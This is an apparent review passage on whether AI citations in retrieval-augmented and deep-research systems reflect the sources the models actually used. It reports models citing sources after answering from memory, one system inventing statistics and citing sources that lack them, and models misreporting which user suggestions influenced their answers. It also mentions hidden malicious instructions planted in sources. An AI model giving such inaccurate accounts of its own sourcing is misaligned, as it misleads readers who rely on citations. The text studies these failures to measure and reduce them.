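The study tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. It traced errors in the final report backward, starting with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator's sentence was faithful to its input and correctly cited, the study next checked the agent that had supplied that input, and continued back as far as the original web page if necessary.

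| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Final errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Error rate in the orchestrator's own sentences | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Hallucinations among final errors | 31% | 11% | 95% |

Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were lost or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal number of a note instead of a web page. TrajectoryKit, which runs entirely on a small open model, often invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them.

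In AI-Q, the orchestrator accounts for most of the final errors, even though the researcher is much less reliable, with errors in 70.8% of its sentences. This is partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. The tracing method also raises the orchestrator's share, because it works backward from the end and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

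Agents that condensed one document at a time had the lowest error rates, from 0.9% to 14.9%. The AI-Q searcher that summarized several documents together was wrong in 62.0% of its sentences. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator short extracts from single pages instead of the researchers' notes. On 50 questions, this raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, without reducing report quality. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much. The standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so the five-point gain is promising but uncertain.

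The judge adds further uncertainty. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its label matched the one people had agreed on 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Two annotators working separately had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, so people also find these errors hard to classify.

### Citing during or after writing

A model can cite sources as it writes an answer, or a system can add citations afterward. Citing during writing worked much better in early results. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ASQA questions from memory and then attached the most similar passage to each sentence, citation recall was 26.7. Recall was 73.6 when ChatGPT read the passages first and cited them as it wrote.

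That comparison changes two things at once, because the answers from memory were written without the sources. Those answers were often correct, but they didn't resemble any retrieved passage closely enough to be matched to it. Attaching only one passage to each sentence also excludes cases where several passages together support a sentence.

*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives a fairer comparison because it compares two sets of citations for the same answers. Two large models answered questions and cited passages as they wrote. The researchers then removed those citations and used Granite-3.2-8B, a small model trained for the task, to add new ones.

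| Answers written by | Citations added by | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | the same model | 61.4 | 58.1 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Granite, afterwards | 54.8 | 65.9 | 59.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | the same model | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Granite, afterwards | 54.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 |

Overall quality was nearly equal. The added citations were more often relevant but left more statements without full support. The difference may reflect Granite's training more than the timing, though Onweller and colleagues mention a 2025 comparison that also found a trade-off between coverage and correctness. In the FullCite experiments, searching after writing did far better than both models on ASQA but not on BioASQ, so neither order is always better.

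A system can also choose the evidence before it writes. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had Gemini select short passages from the sources, group them by planned sentence, and then write each sentence from its group, which became the citation. They compared this with Gemini citing whole documents as it wrote, and asked people to check both.

| | Whole documents, cited while writing | Passages chosen first |
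|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions: sentences fully supported | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Answers to questions: time to check | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Summaries: sentences fully supported | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Summaries: time to check | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |

Checking took roughly half the time because the cited text was about 45 times shorter. Support rose for answers but fell for summaries, where Gemini tended to add details from the text around the chosen passages. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the next one. A checker that could extend a passage by one sentence would fix many of these citations.

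A separate model can also repair the citations. Qian and colleagues had one model write an answer with citations, then had another add missing citations and delete irrelevant ones without changing the text. This design is sensible if the citations are meant to support the claims rather than to record what the first model used.

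## Whether the model used the sentences it cites

Suppose a model learned in training when the Harlow Bridge opened. It receives the six source sentences, writes the date from memory and cites s3, "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931." The citation passes every test of support, including citation recall and precision. But s3 didn't influence the claim, because the model would have written the same date without it. As in the Berlin example, the citation is correct but doesn't show where the claim came from.

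A second model has no prior information about the bridge, so it copies the date from s3 and cites it. Both models produce the same output, so researchers have to intervene to tell them apart. They can add, change or remove source text, or study the computation inside the model, but these methods don't always give the same result.

### Planting a phrase

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages and cited them phrase by phrase. The researchers then copied a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, into a different passage and ran the model again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" contains no claim about penguins, so adding it to a passage shouldn't make the model cite that passage if citations record where information came from.

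The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had earlier judged that passage relevant but not cited it, 55% when it had cited the passage for something else, and 12% when the passage was random. Wallat and colleagues take this to mean that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized, where the model picks a source to fit an answer from memory.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The rates also seem to leave out answers in which the copied phrase didn't reappear, since the 12% is 116 of 936 cases and the researchers had altered passages for 1,344 questions. Most importantly, a citation that moves to a planted phrase shows that the model matches words when it cites, but not where the answer came from. The model could have written the answer from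 the original passage and only then chosen a citation by matching words.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still among its sources.

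Khan and Bhuyan also counted how often the model cited the same passage without the planted words. This control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. When they counted any citation to such a passage, the rate was 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them. The high rates came from the selection, since they had chosen passages that the model already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, planting the words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. The 55% for Command R+ comes from the same kind of passage and has no such control, so it needs the most caution.

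Adding the planted words to passages that the model had retrieved but not cited led it to cite those passages for 14.0% of claims on the question set that Wallat and colleagues had used, and for 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% on three other sets. The gap between 14% and 57% could come from differences in the model, the choice of phrase or the counting, since Khan and Bhuyan included answers in which the phrase didn't reappear.

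One study mainly tested whether training a model to answer correctly also improves its citations. It compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other teams had built from that model by rewarding correct answers. All three scored within five points of the original model on every question set. The test could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

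### Changing the fact

A more direct test is to change the fact in the source. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a value that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the source if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

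| Model | Claims from memory | Claims from memory that carried a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models cited a passage for at least 89% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for claims from the source. Within the Qwen family, the larger models generally relied on memory more, probably because they had memorized more. All six are small models from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

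The percentages also depend on how far the researchers moved the dates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 4.6% when they moved a date by two to five years, 8.2% for the standard change of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for a change of 120 to 200 years. The model ignored the false date more often when it was less plausible. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its results, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false value but also gave the true one and objected that the source seemed wrong.

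A replacement also has to change everything in the source that reveals the original value. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. Similarly, in the Harlow Bridge source, replacing "1931" with "1951" would change s3 but leave s4, which says that work began in 1929 and the bridge opened two years later. A model that worked out 1931 from s4 would then appear to have used its memory.

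#### What a support check can detect

Abbas and colleagues also used entailment models to check support. The scores were no better than chance at distinguishing claims made from memory from claims based on the source, and the researchers concluded that such checks can't detect this failure. That conclusion holds for the thought experiment, where s3 supports the date, but their own data are weaker evidence for it. After they replaced the value, no passage cited for a claim from memory still contained the original value, at least for Qwen2.5-7B. The passage contradicted the claim, and the checker missed a contradiction that a good entailment model should have detected.

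The best signal was the difference in the probability of the disputed word with and without the passages. Its AUROC averaged 0.79. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) looks for the same distinction in a model's internal states. On samples of 50, classifiers that read a single layer reached 0.75 to 0.90 at the best layer of each of four models, but that layer was different in each model. Abbas and colleagues consider their signal too inaccurate to act on, and point out that it measures what a model knew rather than what it used.

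#### Altering is not the same as removing

Suppose the first model, which can give the date from memory, receives a source in which the date is 1951 throughout. It may well write 1951, because developers train models to follow the documents they receive. The replacement test would then count its original claim as coming from the source. But if the researchers removed the date instead, the model would still write 1931, so the source had no influence by the definition used here. The tests can give different results for the same model because replacement tests whether it follows its memory or the source when they conflict, and removal tests whether it needed the source at all. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as the share of claims for which memory overrode the source. The share that the models could have written without any source is probably higher.

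### Removing sentences

Removing part of the input and observing the effect is called ablation. It can test two properties of a group of source sentences:

- The group is **necessary** for an output if the model no longer produces the output when the group is missing.
- The group is **sufficient** for an output if the model still produces it when the group is all that remains.

These conditions resemble those for a minimal evidence set, but they concern what the model writes, not what a reader should accept. *Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) shows the difference in small experiments. Some of the tasks required a model to follow a chain of three records to an answer in the last one. When Allchin hid the rest of the chain, the model often copied the only value it could still see. Similarly, a model given only s2, "Marr was born in Porto", might write that the designer of the Harlow Bridge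 was born in Porto because it sees no other city. Sentence s2 would then be sufficient for the output, but it doesn't support the claim.

#### Removing one sentence at a time

The simplest ablation method, leave-one-out, removes each source sentence in turn and records how far the probability of the output falls. Suppose that a model has no knowledge of the Harlow Bridge and gives "1931" these probabilities, with the other source sentences unchanged:

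| Sentences kept | Probability of "1931" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| s3 and s4 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| s4 only | 0.93 | 2.59 |
| s3 only | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Removing s3 lowers the probability by 0.02 and removing s4 lowers it by 0.01, so leave-one-out shows almost no effect. But the model depends heavily on the two sentences together. Either one is sufficient for the date, so the model can use one when the other is removed. This happens whenever a claim has several valid evidence sets.

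A model that wrote the date from memory would show the same small drops. Only the last row separates the two cases, because a model that remembered the date might still give it a probability of 0.90 without either sentence.

This creates a problem for methods that use leave-one-out scores to infer whether the model relied on memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a method that divides each positive drop by the total of all the drops. The method labels a passage as a source of the claim if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. Dividing by the total hides how small the drops were. If s3 and s4 were the only sentences with positive drops, both would pass easily, whether the model depended on them or could have produced the date from memory.

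Leave-one-out works better when sentences support a claim only jointly. If the source contained s1 and s2 but not s5, a model that didn't know the designer's birthplace would need both sentences, and removing either would sharply lower the probability of "Porto". Leave-one-out would therefore identify both, while methods that score each sentence separately for support tend to miss such pairs.

#### ContextCite

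Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, remove many random combinations instead of single sentences. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a random subset of the source sentences, keeping each one with a probability of one half.
2. Give the model the question and only those sentences, and calculate the probability p that it would produce its original output.
3. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds have no limits, so a straight-line formula fits them better.
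4. After repeating this for, say, 32 subsets, find the weights that best predict the log-odds from the sentences present.

The formula in the last step is:

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v_i is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was missing, and w_i is its score. The fitting method, LASSO, also adds a penalty for the total size of the scores, which pushes most of them to zero. This suits the problem because a generated statement usually depends on only a few source sentences. It also saves computation. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a source with 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs.

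An unpenalized fit to the four cases in the table gives s3 a weight of about 2.65 and s4 a weight of about 2.49. Each weight is the average of the sentence's effect when the other sentence is present and its effect when the other is missing. Adding s3 raises the log-odds by about 0.36 when s4 is present and by about 4.95 when it is missing. Adding s4 raises them by about 0.19 when s3 is present and by about 4.78 when it is missing. Both sentences now have large scores because some of the subsets leave out the other one.

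The fit still describes the model poorly. A sum of weights can't represent the fact that either sentence alone is enough, so the formula predicts a probability of 0.26 with neither sentence and just over 0.80 with one, when the true values are 0.10 and about 0.93. The scores show which sentences matter but exaggerate the effect of removing only one.

The method also weakens as the same fact appears more often. If five sentences all give the date, each makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in 1/16 of random subsets. Among 32 subsets, an average of only one would lack all five. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses Shapley values, which average a sentence's effect over every order in which the sentences could be added. With five interchangeable sentences, each would come first in a fifth of the orders and so get a fifth of the credit. With two sentences, the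 Shapley values equal the unpenalized weights, 2.65 and 2.49.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers and summaries by two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the sentences with the highest scores and measured how much the probability of the output fell. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and the other methods they compared. When someone had hidden malicious instructions in a source to control the answer, ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time.

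#### Repeated facts in real documents

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines the effect of repetition in long documents with page images. One existing method labels evidence by hiding each part of a page in turn, choosing the part whose absence makes the answer least likely, and discarding ambiguous cases. This method kept 68% of the 115 questions whose answer appeared in one place, but 37% of the 30 whose answer had a copy elsewhere on the page. A benchmark built this way would contain too few of the cases in which hiding one part at a time fails.

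Allchin's experiments suggest a way to handle repetition. Allchin planted several copies of the record that contained the answer, and hiding any one of them changed nothing. Allchin could identify all the copies by keeping only one record at a time and checking whether the model still answered correctly. This test shows which copies were sufficient, but not which one the model read. For s3 and s4, the most accurate report is therefore that either sentence was sufficient and the model needed one of them.

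### The cost of tracing

Every ablation requires another run of the model on much of the source. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to estimate every leave-one-out score at once. ContextCite also needs the probability of the output, which companies often don't provide for their models.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by training a separate model on the prompts and responses of the model being explained. The separate model learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which response sentences, and can then estimate their influence without running the original model again. The paper calls this approach observational rather than causal. Since s3 goes naturally with the claim about 1931 whether or not the model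 used it, this method would probably credit s3 in the thought experiment too.

Attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, provides a signal that takes less computation because the model already calculates these weights as it writes. But attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the output depends on it. In one of Allchin's tasks, the source recorded several values for the same item and only the last was correct. The small models that Allchin trained gave substantial attention to outdated values in every example. Their attention was so spread out that it took 13 to 15 of the 32 records to account for 90% of it, although fewer than two were enough for the answer. In the three-record chains, attention could also miss the middle record, which some models had already processed by the time they wrote the answer.

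Attention is more reliable when researchers calibrate it with ablations. A model has many attention heads, each of which produces its own attention weights. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) run ablations on a set of training examples to learn how much to trust each head. They can then estimate influence on new outputs without further ablations, about as accurately as methods that run ablations every time.

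### Comparing stated citations with traced ones

Researchers who can trace influence can compare it with what a model cites. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that accept text, images, audio and video. It adds up the attention from each generated sentence to each source unit (a text passage, an image, or about a second of audio or video). It uses only the last third of the model's layers and needs no extra runs.

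The method was tested by keeping a model's answer fixed, hiding the units the method had selected, and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. It fell further than when the same number of random units were hidden, for all three models and all three kinds of source. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the drop was 77% to 96% as large as with units chosen by leave-one-out.

When asked to cite its sources, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave a valid citation in 82% of its answers about documents, but in only 38% for audio and 31% for video. When it did cite audio, hiding the traced units lowered the probability of the answer 3.1 times as much as hiding the cited ones. For documents, the ratio was 1.7. Of 120 audio answers that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions. Asking for citations also reduced the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%.

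There are several exceptions. Cited and traced video units mattered about equally for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the cited video seconds and document passages mattered more than the traced ones. Only with audio did the cited units matter less than the traced ones for all three models.

Another exception is when the test covers one sentence of an answer at a time, which is closest to evidence extraction. For documents, hiding the passages Qwen2.5-Omni-7B cited for a sentence lowered the sentence's log-probability by 0.349 per token more than hiding random passages did, compared with 0.376 for the traced passages. The effect of the cited passages was also more specific to that sentence. In text, a model's own citations can therefore come close to the passages that influenced it. The tracing method also ranked large units in documents too high and found only about a quarter of the effect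 for MiniCPM-o 4.5. Training the attention weights on ablations raised that share to 96%.

Yan and colleagues also compared the traces with evidence that people had marked. Leave-one-out and ContextCite ranked the units for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by their measured effect on the answer, but their rankings matched the marked evidence less closely than attention's did. Their AUROC on documents was 0.72 and 0.74, compared with 0.83 for attention. This suggests that influence and support are different, because otherwise the methods that measure influence most directly should have matched the marked evidence best.

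### Asking the model what it relied on

In their test of whether models can report influence themselves, Zhou and colleagues considered information that points to a known answer X. A model answers once with the information and four times without it:

- The information is influential if the model answers X with it and at most once in four without it.
- It is not influential if the model doesn't answer X with it, or still answers X at least three times in four without it.
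- If the model answers X with it and exactly twice without it, the case isn't scored.

By this definition, s3 is not influential for the model that already knew the date, and it is influential for the second model if no other sentence gives the date.

Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none". A model can fail by omitting information that influenced its answer or by naming information that did not. The frontier models' scores are balanced accuracies, which give the two kinds of error equal weight. The table shows six of the eleven models.

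| Model | Credited an influential suggestion | Credited a suggestion that made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of the models rarely reported that a suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini usually did, but it reported the same influence almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference.

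#### Counterfactual training

Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models to do better. They took each model's answers, ran the model again without the information, and rewrote only the final line to match the result, so they needed no human labels. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.80 to 0.90 for Qwen3-14B, and from about 0.6 to 0.87 and 0.85 for two models based on DeepSeek-R1. On the larger set of questions that the frontier models had answered, the three main trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81.

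Part of this task is easy because when a model gives the same wrong answer that a user suggested, the suggestion was probably responsible. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scored 0.76 to 0.89 without using a model. In the harder cases, every answer matches the suggestion, so that rule is no better than guessing. The trained models scored 0.69 to 0.82 on these cases, so they had learned more than the rule.

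Other researchers have trained models to report such influences in their reasoning, the text a model writes before its final answer. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy was 0.74 for the reasoning but still 0.50 for the final answer, which is the part a user reads.

#### From suggestions to source sentences

The results for frontier models concern a single remark such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Citing one sentence from a long document is a different task, and a model might do better or worse at it. Some evidence suggests that the training carries over to passages. The training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on science questions with a passage arguing for a wrong answer. But a model trained only on user suggestions did worse than an untrained one on these passages.

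The definition would also cause problems when two source sentences give the same fact. Without s3, the model in the ablation example still gives 1931 with a probability of 0.93, so it has about a 97% chance of giving that date in at least three of four attempts. Without s4, the chance is 98%. Neither sentence would count as influential, and the correct final line would be "none", although the model rarely produces the date when both are removed. Zhou and colleagues tested several pieces of information together only when they pointed to different answers, so this problem didn't arise. Cited documents often repeat a fact, so the test would have to remove groups of sentences as well as single ones.

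### How a model decides to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026) studies what causes one model, Llama-3.1-8B, to cite a document. The model answered simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated fact of the same form. The researchers told it to cite the document only if it had used it. They then copied the results of individual steps in the model's computation from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If copying a step's result makes a citation appear or disappear, that step helps control the citation.

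Several parts of the model together control citation. An early layer seems to mark a name in the document, such as "Uganda", and the mark carries over to the same name in the question. Middle layers combine this mark with other signals, and later layers raise the probability of a citation. Corrupting one attention head in the middle layers was enough to remove more than 60% of the citing behavior, but no single head could produce it alone.

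The researchers also found that making the parts they had identified 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening some of those parts removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. If citing can change while the answer stays the same, citing and answering must be at least partly separate, as post-rationalization would require. The point at which the model writes its answer was also not among the strongest influences on whether it cited.

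The study doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the researchers didn't trace how the model produced them. Matching names was also an unusually good guide in this test. The relevant document named the subject of the question and the unrelated one didn't, so a model could decide correctly from the name alone. A harder test would include a document that names Uganda but not its capital. When the researchers tried the same adjustment on questions that needed several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The relative gain is large, but the low final share shows that these parts of the model can explain only a little of the task.

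### Whether support is enough

One view is that a reader only needs the cited sentence to support the claim. Someone who reads s3 and trusts it has good reason to believe the bridge opened in 1931, however the date got into the answer. People often cite a source they looked up for something they already knew, and nobody considers that misleading. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce, but this seems wrong, because the value of s3 as evidence depends on how reliable s3 is. If the model recalled the date from a different source, the agreement between that source and s3 may even be additional evidence.

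Wallat and colleagues take the opposite view, especially for law and medicine. Readers in those fields may be unable to judge whether a complicated document supports a claim, so they treat the citation as a sign that the model worked from the document. Even an expert who could judge every citation may check only 3 of 40, and their confidence in the other 37 then depends on how the system usually produces its claims.

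Starting from memory can also bias the choice of source. A model that starts with 1931 and looks for a match will cite s3 and pass over s7, the added sentence that gives 1932. This is a serious objection to relying on support alone, but a separate search for contradictions, which minimal sets also require, would fix the problem without any information about influence.

Some questions require knowing what the model used. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's agreement with a user's suggested answer is independent evidence only if the model would have given that answer anyway. A hospital that updates its dosage guidelines needs to know whether its system will follow the new document or repeat an old figure from memory. A developer trying to find out why a model dated the bridge's opening to 1974 has to trace the error to s6, which a search for supporting sentences would not return.

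A reader checking one claim against a short, clear source only needs to know whether the source supports it. Whether the model used s3 doesn't change how well s3 supports the claim. Influence matters more to people who have to rely on answers they won't check, or who need to predict what a system will do when its sources change. A system that serves both groups should report support and influence separately, and shouldn't present a citation as a record of what the model used unless someone has tested that.

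Identifying the sentences that influenced an answer can also help a model check that answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the source sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether they showed the answer to be correct. The model was considerably better at recognizing its own errors this way than when it reread the whole source.
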